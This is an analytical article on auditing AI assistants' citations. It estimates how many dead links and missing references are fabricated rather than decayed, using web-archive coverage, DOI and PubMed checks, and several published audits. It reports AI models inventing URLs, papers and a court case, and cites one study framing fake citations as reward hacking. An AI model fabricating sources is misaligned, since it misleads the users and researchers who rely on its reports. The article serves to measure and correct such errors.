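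That average gives each assistant equal weight, although ChatGPT supplied about 80% of the addresses and Mistral fewer than 7,000. Counting all the addresses together raises the assistants' rate to 0.88%, nearly six times Google's. ChatGPT's rate was 1.01%, while Mistral's was 0.12%, slightly below Google's. These figures cover only links that somebody clicked, so they are weak evidence about links that readers ignored.

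Law also tested links that assistants had cited, whether or not anyone clicked them. This time the comparison group was the top 20 Google results for 400,000 searches, and 0.84% of those results returned a 404. The rate for cited links was 2.38% for ChatGPT, 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Copilot. Only ChatGPT was clearly worse than ordinary search. Law suggests that Perplexity and Gemini match Google because they get their links from Google's index. If so, their dead links would mostly be decayed rather than fabricated.

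But this test may have missed many fabricated links. Law could look up a link's status only if Ahrefs' crawler had already recorded the address, and a crawler is less likely to have recorded an address that never existed. About a third of the assistants' links had no record. More than half of Gemini's had none, so its close match with Google doesn't rule out a substantial number of fabricated links.

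ChatGPT's excess of about 1.5 percentage points over Google may reflect outdated addresses as well as fabricated ones. Search engines revisit pages and can drop dead ones, but a model's memory stays as it was, so ChatGPT may recall addresses that used to work. Law mentions this possibility himself. His best evidence of fabrication comes from Ahrefs' own blog, where assistants sent visitors to a newsletter page and a page about internal links, neither of which exists. A site's owner can usually say whether a page ever existed, which no outside comparison can establish.

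Human-written texts can also serve as a comparison group, provided the links are of similar age. Chapekis and colleagues found that 6% of the links on government pages and 11% of the reference links on Wikipedia were dead. The government links may have had years to decay, so finding 6% dead links in an AI report on its first day doesn't show that the report is equally reliable. A fairer comparison would use links from human-written reports on the same subject, published in the same month. Where that isn't possible, an auditor can adjust for age, as the Columbia Journalism Review did with a measure it called the Relative Rot Rate. After this adjustment, links in the Health section of the New York Times had rotted about 17% less often than the newspaper's links overall.

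For an assistant that searches the web, the most useful comparison is with ordinary search results for the same questions. The auditor should collect both sets of links on the same day and test them with the same software from the same place, so that blocking and checker errors affect both. The two sets should also contain similar kinds of pages, since home pages last longer than event listings. If the assistant's links still fail more often, it probably invented some of them or recalled outdated ones from memory.

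## What the presence or absence of an archived copy shows

When an assistant's links fail more often than ordinary search results, the auditor must still work out which dead links point to pages that never existed. The strength of the archive test depends on *m*, the share of real dead pages that have no archived copy.

A missing archived copy multiplies the odds that a dead link was fabricated by about 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of decayed links that have no archived copy. If fabrication and decay were equally likely beforehand, the probability of fabrication rises to 83% when *m* is 0.2 and to 65% when *m* is 0.55. If decayed links outnumber fabricated ones ten to one, the probability is only 15% when *m* is 0.55.

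An auditor can't derive *m* from the share of the web that archives hold, because dead pages are less likely than live ones to have an archived copy. Internet Archive staff looked up the 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine and reported copies of about 76% of the live pages and 62% of the dead ones. One likely reason is that crawlers have less time to find a page that disappears early.

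### Early measurements

The coverage studies that Rao and colleagues cite date from 2015 or earlier. The best known is *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, for which Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) took 1,000 addresses from each of four sources in the winter of 2010 to 2011. They searched web archives and the temporary copies that Google, Bing and Yahoo kept of indexed pages.

| Source of the 1,000 addresses | With a copy anywhere | With a copy in the Internet Archive |
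|---|---|---|
| Delicious, a bookmarking site | 975 | 408 |
| DMOZ, a web directory | 907 | 783 |
| Search engine indexes | 775 | 170 |
| Bitly, a link shortener | 352 | 70 |

The paper's abstract gives the share of addresses with an archived copy as 35% to 90%, including copies held by search engines. Google and Bing kept theirs for a month at most, so those copies wouldn't have helped with a link that had been dead longer. The Internet Archive alone had copies of between 7% and 78% of the addresses, partly because it took at least 6 to 24 months to publish what it had crawled. Hardly any of its copies dated from after 2008.

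Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that publicity largely determines whether a page gets archived. People had submitted the DMOZ and Delicious addresses by hand, and the Internet Archive used DMOZ as a starting list for its crawler. Bitly links often seemed to lead to private or temporary pages.

A year later, AlSum, Weigle and colleagues (2013), in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language*, reported that the Internet Archive covered 79% to 98% of their samples. But they had shortened every address to the site's home page before looking it up, so a report deep in a government site counted as covered even if the archive held only the home page. Drawing some of the samples from DMOZ and the Wayback Machine's own visitor logs also favored the Internet Archive.

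AlSum and colleagues found that archive coverage varied by language and country. National archives in places such as Iceland, Portugal and Taiwan covered their own domains and languages well, but the researchers knew of no active public archiving projects in India or Africa.

### Coverage in 2026

Detailed figures in the Internet Archive post show that 26% of the pages in the Pew study's sample were dead, and that the Wayback Machine had rescued 16% of the whole sample. About 62% of the dead pages therefore had a copy, and *m* was about 38%. The post's summary mistakenly gives the rescued share as roughly 15% of the dead pages, which would put *m* at 85%.

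Other groups of dead pages give very different values. The third column shows the probability that a reference is fabricated when no archived copy is found, starting from even odds.

| Dead pages | No copy (*m*) | Probability of fabrication | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pew sample | 38% | 72% | The archive imported recent pages from Common Crawl, the source of much of the sample |
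| General web pages in the Pew sample | 52% | 66% | Same |
| General web pages from 2013 | 62% | 62% | Covers one year only |
| European repository home pages | 17% | 85% | Home pages only |
| Links in New York Times pages from 2013 | 5% | 95% | The links came from pages that the archive already held |

Nearly all the dead general pages from the last three years of the sample had archived copies because of the imports from Common Crawl, so this doesn't show that archives now capture almost everything. The 2013 figure is probably a better guide to obscure pages, although archives may have improved since then.

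Macgregor and Davidson found Wayback Machine copies for 680 of the 824 dead repositories. That count doesn't show how many of the papers in them had copies.

For some kinds of address, *m* could be much higher. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million image addresses from a dataset for training AI models and found Wayback Machine dates for only 22.7%. *PixelConfig* (2026) searched the archive for configuration files of the Meta Pixel, a tracking program that websites install. It found files for 68.3% of the Pixels on popular websites but only 18.1% of those on health websites. People cite images and configuration files less often than pages, so these percentages don't apply directly to citations. But if health pages have similar gaps, the archive test is weakest in a field where dead links are common.

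A page that was online only briefly is also less likely to have been archived. At the coverage that Paris and colleagues estimated for the German university crawls, a page that was online for only one crawl would have a 54% chance of being missed. If it stayed online for three crawls and each crawl missed pages at random, the chance would fall to 16%. In practice it would fall less, because a page with few links pointing to it is easy to miss every time.

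Internet Archive staff also say that heavy use of JavaScript, login screens, paywalls, and blocks on robots make pages harder to archive. Research assistants often cite research databases and statistical portals, many of which have several of these features.

### News sites that block the archive

Since late 2025, major publishers have deliberately widened the gaps in the Internet Archive's coverage by blocking its crawlers. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that The New York Times began what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block" at that time. It also reports an analysis by Originality AI, a company that detects AI-written text, in which 23 major news sites blocked the archive's main crawler and 241 news sites in nine countries blocked at least one of its four crawlers. Many of the 241 belong to USA Today Co., the largest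 newspaper publisher in the United States. In Fortune, Lozo (2026) describes all 241 as denying access to the crawler, which blurs the difference between blocking the main crawler and blocking any of the four.

The number has probably grown since, because a later article is titled *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The publishers mainly worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead of paying for them. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes a New York Times statement that gives this reason. The Financial Times and Reddit have also restricted archiving.

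Blocking crawlers stops new captures but doesn't by itself erase old ones. A missing copy is therefore still informative for a New York Times article from 2015. For one from 2026, *m* may be close to 1, in which case a missing copy shows almost nothing. Reddit's restrictions could affect many citations, since GPT-5.1 cited the site heavily in the audit by Rao and colleagues.

According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), the Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the archive's API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages. An auditor might therefore find no copy of an article even though the archive had captured it.

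### Copies that a lookup misses

A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. In *Characterizing “Permanently Dead” Links on Wikipedia*, Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022) studied 10,000 links for which InternetArchiveBot had found no usable copy. For 1,082 of them (11%), the Wayback Machine had already held a successful capture. If the archive's lookup service is slow to answer, the bot stops waiting and assumes that no copy exists. After the researchers reported the problem, the Internet Archive ran a slower program over all such links on Wikipedia and repaired 20,080 of them.

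Rao and colleagues used the same lookup service. An audit that sends it thousands of requests and counts every slow reply as a missing copy will overstate how many references are fabricated. Repeating the failed lookups more slowly would catch many of these errors.

Whether a search finds an archived copy also depends on the exact form of the address. Many addresses end in a string of settings, such as a search term, a page number and a display mode. If these settings can vary or appear in a different order, the same page can have more addresses than any archive can capture. Tracking tags create the same problem, so an auditor should remove them and search again.

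An archive can hold many pages from a site and still lack the cited one. Of the 10,000 Wikipedia links, 1,982 had no captures of any kind, but for 87% of those the archive had successfully captured other pages on the same site. Some of the uncaptured addresses were typing errors. Nyayachavadi and colleagues found 219 addresses that differed by a single character from exactly one archived address. In another case, an editor had typed the English "may" instead of the French "mai" in the address of a page about a rugby final.

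Links to archived copies can fail too. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) tracked copies in 17 web archives for 14 months. During that time, copies in four of the archives, including Perma.cc, became unreachable at their old addresses, which did not automatically redirect to the new ones.

### Copies that don't show the page

An archived copy is good evidence that a page existed only if the copy shows the page. Of the 10,000 Wikipedia links, 6,936 had captures but no successful one. Most of these captures were error messages or redirects, often because the archive first visited the address months or years after an editor had added it. An auditor who accepts any capture would count all 6,936 links as decayed, while one who requires a successful capture would count them all as fabricated, even though human editors had added links like these for years before chatbots existed.

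The archive also holds captures of addresses that never worked. It captured 437 of the links on the day they appeared on Wikipedia, and 266 of those captures already showed an error. When Nyayachavadi and colleagues examined such cases by hand, they found that editors had mistyped the address. The archive could capture a fabricated link in the same way once somebody publishes the AI-written text and a crawler follows the link. An auditor should therefore be suspicious if the first capture of a link is later than the text that cites it.

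Even a capture with a success code can lack the page's content. In 2019, the Wayback Machine's visits to Instagram began ending at the login page. *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* (2024) looked for better copies in Archive.today, another web archive, and viewed 1,698 captures from 2018 to November 2019. None showed information about the account in question.

### Dead links from the assistants' own search results

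The best evidence of *m* for AI citations comes from a September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues, although they did not set out to measure it. They used 171,264 conversations that 613 people had downloaded from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and donated for research. The conversations included records of web searches, so the researchers could check whether each cited address had appeared in the search results.

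They then tested every cited address and counted a link as valid if the server returned a success code. If it returned a 404 or 410, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, and called the link "dead" if there was one and "hallucinated" if there wasn't. They labelled time-outs, blocks and server errors "unknown", which made this check more cautious than the main audit by Rao and colleagues.

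ChatGPT cited 159,580 addresses that had appeared in its search results. Of these, 86% worked and about 10% had an unknown status. The rest were dead, and 3,190 of those had no archived copy while 2,566 had one. The table gives the same split for the other assistants and for citations that had not appeared in the search results.

| Citations | Dead, no copy | Dead, with copy | Share with no copy |
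|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from search results | 3,190 | 2,566 | 55% |
| Claude, from search results | 60 | 77 | 44% |
| Grok, from search results | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| DeepSeek, from search results | 132 | 74 | 64% |
| ChatGPT, not from search results | 87 | 68 | 56% |
| Claude, not from search results | 8 | 17 | 32% |

Amani and colleagues treat the 3,190 links as likely hallucinations and call this a "conservative lowerbound". They note that hallucinations occur even among citations selected from search results. They say that no archive covers the whole web, so a missing copy makes fabrication likely but not certain.

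However, ChatGPT can't have invented an address that its search tool gave it. If nearly all of these addresses once led to real pages, the archive test misjudged about 55% of them, so *m* is about 0.55 for ChatGPT's search results. This is an inference from the published counts that the researchers do not draw.

The figure may be unreliable for several reasons. A search index can contain faulty addresses, for example because another site published a broken link. Some live pages may have returned a 404 to the researchers' software. Tracking tags or slow lookups could have caused the researchers to miss archived copies. The conversation records might also list an address as a search result when the model had altered it. The table counts citations, so a dead page that ChatGPT cited repeatedly would count more than once.

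These problems would have to be very large for *m* to be as low as 20%. If half of the 3,190 addresses had never worked, *m* would still be 38%. It would fall to 20% only if about four in five had never worked. Tracking tags specific to ChatGPT are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the shares for Claude and DeepSeek are similar.

The researchers also ran newer models through the companies' developer interfaces, using 1,000 of the donated questions. Among dead links from search results, 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 188 (64%) had no archived copy, compared with 5 of Grok 4.3's 23 (22%). The assistants search different parts of the web, which may account for some of the variation. Reddit and YouTube rank high in ChatGPT's results but do not appear in Claude's, while DeepSeek's include many pages from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. DeepSeek's high share of missing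 copies might mean that archives cover Chinese pages poorly, but 206 dead links are too few to establish this.

### Correcting a fabrication rate

If an auditor has an estimate of *m*, they can correct a rate from the archive test. Suppose that a share *F* of the dead links is fabricated. The links without a copy then consist of all the fabricated ones and a share *m* of the decayed ones:

share without a copy = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *m*

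Solving for *F* gives:

*F* = (share without a copy − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

In the audit by Rao and colleagues, 18.5% of the links from Gemini's deep research agent were dead, and 13.3% were dead with no archived copy. About 72% of the dead links (13.3/18.5) therefore had no copy. If *m* is 0.2, *F* is about 65%, and 12.0% of all the agent's links were fabricated. If *m* is 0.55, *F* is about 38%, and 6.9% were fabricated.

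The table applies the correction to six of the ten systems. All figures are percentages of a system's links.

| System | Fabricated according to the archive test | Corrected, *m* = 0.2 | Corrected, *m* = 0.35 | Corrected, *m* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
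| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5 | 1.9 | About 0 | Impossible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | Impossible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Impossible |

"Impossible" means the formula gives a negative number. Only about 35% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had no copy, so *m* can't have been much higher than 0.35 for the pages it cited, even if it fabricated nothing. The value of 0.55 from ChatGPT's search results therefore doesn't apply to every system. An auditor needs an estimate from similar pages, checked with the same software.

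The correction matters most for systems with low reported fabrication rates. Rao and colleagues report that 3% to 13% of links are fabricated, but the three systems with the lowest rates may have fabricated almost none.

The correction does not change the result for the four OpenAI search models that had no archived copies, because *F* is 100% for any value of *m*.

### Whether the published rates are lower bounds

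When the archive has missed a real page, Rao and colleagues' method counts the link as fabricated, so incomplete archive coverage raises their fabrication rates. They acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that missing copies "over-count hallucinated ones". But they also describe the rates as conservative lower bounds, partly on the mistaken ground that incomplete coverage could make fabricated links look decayed.

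They argue that other errors outweigh this one, because their process did not count 403 responses as dead. But their browser check found that nearly all of those addresses were live or blocked, and leaving out live pages only prevents an overcount. Omitting the 403 responses would make the fabrication rate too low only if many of those addresses were fabricated.

The audit can miss a fabricated link if the invented address returns a success code, sits behind a publisher's robot filter, or has an archived error page. Zhang found that 13.1% of sites return a success code for pages that don't exist, which can be used to roughly estimate the effect of the first problem. If invented links were spread across similar sites, the audit would have caught about 87% of them. For Gemini's deep research agent, allowing for this raises the corrected rate from 12.0% to 13.8% with an *m* of 0.2, and from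 6.9% to 8.0% with an *m* of 0.55.

The published 13.3% would be slightly too low in one case and much too high in the other. The audit counted time-outs and failed connections as dead, which makes an overcount more likely.

### Whether an archived dead link shows that the system searched

Rao and colleagues also treat a large share of archived dead links as evidence that a system searched the web, but a model could have recalled those addresses from its training text.

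The donated conversations contain links that fit this alternative. Among citations that had not appeared in the assistants' recorded search results, Amani and colleagues found 68 dead links with archived copies for ChatGPT and 17 for Claude. Such links made up 6.6% of Claude's citations from outside its search results and 1.4% of those from within them, though the first figure rests on only 259 citations. Some of the addresses may have come from users' messages, and the researchers note that they can identify citations from memory only approximately.

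Citations recalled from memory could even have archived copies more often than citations found by searching. Models recall widely cited pages best, and archives are most likely to hold pages with many links to them. In the donated conversations, citations from outside ChatGPT's search results tended to come from more popular websites. A system that cited famous pages from memory could therefore score as well on this measure as one that searched carefully.

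OpenAI's deep research agent searches the web, so Rao and colleagues are probably right that many of its dead links came from outdated search results. But the archive figures alone can't establish this. A missing copy also doesn't show that a system failed to search, since more than half of the dead links from ChatGPT's own search results had no archived copy.

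## When absence from a catalogue proves that a work does not exist

Some catalogues of publications are close to complete, so a missing entry can be much stronger evidence than a missing copy in a web archive. If a catalogue lists every item of a certain kind and never removes an entry, then an item of that kind that it doesn't list doesn't exist. Few catalogues are that good, so an auditor has to estimate how often a search for a real work would fail. The arithmetic is the same as for archives. A failed search multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 1,000 in a register that misses one real work in 1,000, but only doubles them in a library catalogue that misses half of a town council's reports.

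Even in a perfect register, a search by identifier can miss a real work because the identifier was miscopied. If authors misprint 2% of the identifiers in genuine references, the search can fail for 2% of those references, which caps the factor at 50. The auditor should therefore also search by title.

### DOIs and arXiv numbers

According to Crossref's *Changing or deleting DOIs*, a publisher can't change or fully delete a DOI after registering it. If a publisher registered a DOI by mistake, Crossref can sometimes direct it to a "deleted DOI" page, but only if nobody has distributed the DOI or used it for links. The DOI of a retracted article should lead to a retraction notice.

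A DOI link can therefore fail in two ways. If the DOI lookup service, or resolver, doesn't recognize the DOI, the link probably hasn't decayed, because the publisher couldn't have removed the registration. If the resolver forwards the visitor to a publisher's page that no longer loads, the DOI is registered and the link has decayed. A link checker that records only the final error code can't distinguish the two.

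A work's absence from a single database doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. Several agencies register DOIs, and a search of Crossref's records can miss those registered with DataCite, which serves many data repositories. According to DataCite's *DOI Persistence*, a repository can also deactivate a DOI, which removes it from DataCite's search results and public data service even though the DOI still resolves.

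*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI models' orthodontic advice, accounted for both problems. The researchers checked 143 DOIs and recorded a DOI as absent only if Crossref and the resolver both returned a definite 404. As a control, they ran five DOIs they knew to exist through the same procedure, and all five resolved. This control would expose a checker that fails on every DOI.

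An unregistered DOI shows that the number is wrong, but the work may still be real. Publishers sometimes register a different DOI from the one they published, which Crossref lists as a common problem. Chatbots also attach wrong DOIs to real papers. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues, in which only 16% to 20% of the DOIs for real papers were accurate. If all the inaccurate DOIs were unregistered, finding an unregistered DOI would multiply the odds of fabrication by only about 1.2. The study tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard, among others, so newer models may do better.

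An arXiv number consists of the year, the month and a running number, and arXiv keeps a record of withdrawn papers. A number with an impossible month, or one higher than the last issued that month, can't belong to any paper. But an invented number within the month's range nearly always belongs to a different paper.

### PubMed numbers and ISBNs

PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, also numbers its articles roughly in sequence. It has about 37 million records, so an invented eight-digit number that starts with 1, 2 or 3 will usually belong to a real article. Rao and colleagues describe an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, but their PubMed numbers belonged to unrelated papers.

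People can cause the same mismatch by accident. *Generation of a cleaned dataset* reports a check of the publication list of the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a long-running British health study. The check often found PubMed numbers that had been cut short but were still valid and belonged to other papers.

An auditor can test an ISBN without looking it up. For a 13-digit ISBN, the test multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The total must be a multiple of ten. For 978-0-306-40615-7, it is 100. Any single wrong digit makes the ISBN fail, but a random number has a one in ten chance of passing, so a valid check digit is weak evidence that the book exists. Most books published before about 1970 never had an ISBN.

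### Law reports, court dockets and tables of contents

Law reports are volumes of court decisions, and lawyers cite a case by its volume and page. The pages don't change after printing, so anyone can look up which case is there. The docket number a court assigns to each case provides a second check.

Both checks exposed a fabrication in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited *Varghese*, an appeals court decision that ChatGPT had invented. The page they cited was in another court's decision. The appeals court's clerk said the docket number belonged to a different case and no party named Varghese had appeared there since 2010.

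Free legal databases are less complete than the courts' own records. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked AI-written legal citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court records, and classed those without a match as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Across all subjects, 35.4% of the 40,840 citations were classed as unverifiable and 42.9% as fabricated. The researchers note that a missing source can make a real citation look fabricated, but not the reverse.

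The table of contents of a journal issue or conference volume lists every work in it. *GhostCite* (2026), an audit of 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences, used one to check a citation in a 2022 paper. The citation was to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" in the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, a conference on operating systems. Google Scholar and the computer science index DBLP had no match, which proves little, but the complete proceedings didn't contain the paper either.

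That shows the reference is false as written, but the work could still exist in another venue or under another title. The same two indexes had no match for a paper by Kenny and Keane on explaining neural networks, cited as a 2019 conference paper. A longer manual search found it, with the same authors and venue but a much longer title. The reference gave page numbers, so an auditor with the proceedings could probably have used them to find the paper.

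### Works that catalogues often miss

Absence from a general catalogue is weak evidence that a work does not exist. The software for *GhostCite* flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking them by hand and found that 51% were valid and 19% cited websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources. Only 29% were invalid, including 136 references that gave wrong details for real works.

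Local government reports are especially hard to check. A council may publish a report only on its own website, without an ISBN or DOI, and it may not be in any national catalogue. An older book may appear only in the catalogues of a few libraries. A failed search in Crossref or Google Scholar is almost no evidence that works like these don't exist, so the auditor has to ask the council or search the right library's catalogue.

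Checking whether articles in other languages exist requires catalogues that cover those languages. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* describes a search of PubMed, Crossref's DOI lookup, Google Scholar and CNKI, a large Chinese index. The two reviewers labelled any article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated, including 13 of the 39 citations from the Chinese model DeepSeek. Searching CNKI makes the label more credible, but the reviewers would also have labelled a real article as fabricated if it was missing from all four catalogues.

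Whole journals can also disappear. *Open Is Not Forever* (Laakso, Matthias and Jahn, 2021) identified 174 open-access journals that vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019 because no comprehensive open archive had preserved them. The researchers traced the journals through bibliographic indexes and the Wayback Machine. If such a journal never registered DOIs, every title search for one of its articles may fail. The auditor may find only an old index entry for the journal, which makes the reference plausible but doesn't confirm it.

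### Working identifiers that lead to the wrong work

A working identifier shows only that some work exists, so an auditor has to read the record it leads to. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 identifiers that three AI models with access to ten search tools cited while answering unsolved biomedical questions. About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first check overestimated the number of missing records more than tenfold because it counted lookups that failed under rate limits as missing.

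More than 99% of the identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7% for GLM-5.1. Most of GLM-5.1's fabricated identifiers were clinical trial numbers that it generated from its training knowledge.

Jeong then had a language model read each cited record's title and abstract and judge whether the record supported the claim. In 15.9% of cases, it judged that the record did not. For example, one AI answer gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a Covid-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the PubMed number it cited led to an eye study that did not mention a vaccine.

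Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations, but the judge model only checked whether the cited paper supported the claim, so the 15.9% can include cases where a model cited the intended paper but misreported its findings. With a judge model from a different company, the figure was 10.6%. In a small check, human reviewers without medical expertise also flagged fewer citations than the first judge.

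An auditor can quickly catch a wrong number if the reference also gives a title and authors to compare with the record. If it gives only a number, the auditor has to compare the record with the claim, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

### Phantom references before language models

Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. The publisher Elsevier had made up the article to show authors how to format a reference. By October 2017, 398 records in the citation index Web of Science cited it. Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, whose authors, Harzing and Kroonenberg think, forgot to delete the example from a template.

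Checking registers can expose this phantom. Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* points out that a DOI given for it leads to a "DOI not found" page. A real journal with almost the same name began only in 2002.

Software other than language models can also spread false references. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a real machine learning paper, under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the citation button on OpenReview, which hosts conference papers. The button supplied that same wrong title.

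An audit therefore has to allow for a background rate. In *GhostCite*, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the average was 0.89%. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, when the conferences published 14,607 papers. About 235 papers were affected that year, compared with about 130 expected at the earlier average rate. An auditor who blamed language models for all 235 would be counting more than twice the apparent increase of about 105.

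The background is much smaller for auditors who require false details as well as absence from a catalogue, as Denny and colleagues did. They examined computing education papers from 2021 onwards, but all 30 references they confirmed as fabricated came from 2025 and 2026.

### Subtracting the background from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, subtracted the background rate. They took 111 million references from papers posted or published between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN, and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

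Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* sets out the process:

1. Leave out references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the total.
2. Search for each remaining title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open databases, and allow for small differences in wording.
3. Use GPT-4o-mini to remove unmatched references to news articles, policy documents and other non-academic works. Extract misread titles again and repeat the search. This left 1.54% of references unmatched.
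4. Search Google Scholar for the rest. Accept a reference if the work has its own record, if an entry known only from citations has at least three of them, or if the exact title turns up in at least three records.

Some real works still had no match, including articles in non-English publications. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding journals and other venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. They then used the unmatched rate in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the background:

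fabricated references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

The actual calculation also adjusts for changes in which venues authors cite. The table shows the results for August 2025.

| Source of papers | Unmatched rate above background | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
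| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, using an exponential curve to project the last months.

The subtraction works only if the databases miss about the same share of real works every month. That may not hold for recent papers, because they cite new works that databases have had little time to list and other authors have had little time to cite. So some of the 2025 excess could be real works. But this delay can't easily explain why arXiv papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references.

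Other errors make the estimate too low. The method accepts references that pair a real title with invented authors. It would also accept the Elsevier phantom, which easily passes the three-citation test. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that exist only in reference lists, so this problem is probably getting worse.

### Why the Lancet audit found only 4,046

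*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the Lancet audit of biomedical papers, counted individual references instead of estimating an excess. It scanned about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. These contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed number.

Their software compared each of the 97.1 million references with the record that its number led to. If the two didn't match, filters removed mismatches caused by text errors or informal abbreviations of real titles. The software then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an error if the work existed under a different number.

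This left 4,046 fabricated references. (The figure of 4,406 given in connection with Retraction Watch's coverage has two digits swapped.) In a blind check of 500 entries, the software was right 91% of the time when it flagged a reference, so about 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabricated. The check didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed.

The two totals cover different periods and collections, but that explains only a small part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in a single month, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, or roughly one in 7,700 references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 20 times as high.

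The requirement for a PubMed number is probably the main reason. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter the Lancet audit only if the reference carried a number belonging to another article. Topaz and colleagues excluded the other 28.5 million references, which they describe as mostly websites, books and grey literature (reports and other works published outside journals and commercial presses). Invented articles without a number would also have been in that group, and they would need to make up only about 1.2% of it to account for the whole rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Badalova and Mayr write in their comparison of the audits that a DOI was also enough for inclusion, but the Lancet letter mentions only PubMed numbers.

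Topaz and colleagues avoided most works that indexes don't cover by checking only references presented as indexed in PubMed. Zhao and colleagues kept academic works of every kind and relied on the subtraction to remove the real ones their searches missed.

Topaz and colleagues didn't subtract a background rate, and their data begin too late to measure one from before ChatGPT. But they found only about four fabrications per 10,000 papers in 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that, as they note, papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so many papers published in 2023 were submitted before chatbots were widely used. Subtracting the full 2023 rate would lower the late 2025 figure only from 51 to 47 per 10,000.

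The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum for one kind of fabrication, in which an invented title appears with a real article's number. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the overall scale, but an auditor can't use it to tell which unmatched references are fabricated.

Neither audit shows that a language model invented every reference it counted. CIDRAP describes a pattern that Topaz and colleagues associate with paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In 2025, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria.

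## Whether decay excuses a reference nobody can find

In the best-documented disputes, people accused of citing works that don't exist blamed formatting, a wrong draft or the obscurity of the source. None of them claimed that the works were real and had since disappeared. That would be a convenient excuse, because real pages disappear all the time and an outsider can rarely prove that a particular one never existed.

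### Excuses people have given

In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission published a report on childhood illness that cites more than 500 sources. Seven of them don't appear to exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. The White House press secretary replied that there were "some formatting issues", Dolby reported in *The White House Blames ‘Formatting Issues’ for the MAHA Report’s Citation Problems*. A health department spokesperson called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors".

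The government's own corrections contradict the claim that these were formatting errors. Kennard and Manto (2025), in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, describe how a new version replaced all seven references, five of them with completely different ones. Correcting a reference's format would not have changed which work it cited. The other two replacements were real studies by authors named in the original references, so those two originals may have been garbled references to real papers.

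Formatting did explain some of the report's other problems. Dozens of its citations had broken links, missing or incorrect authors, or wrong issue numbers. When an excuse fits dozens of ordinary errors, readers can easily accept it for seven invented studies too. They could accept decay as an excuse in the same way if a report had many dead links.

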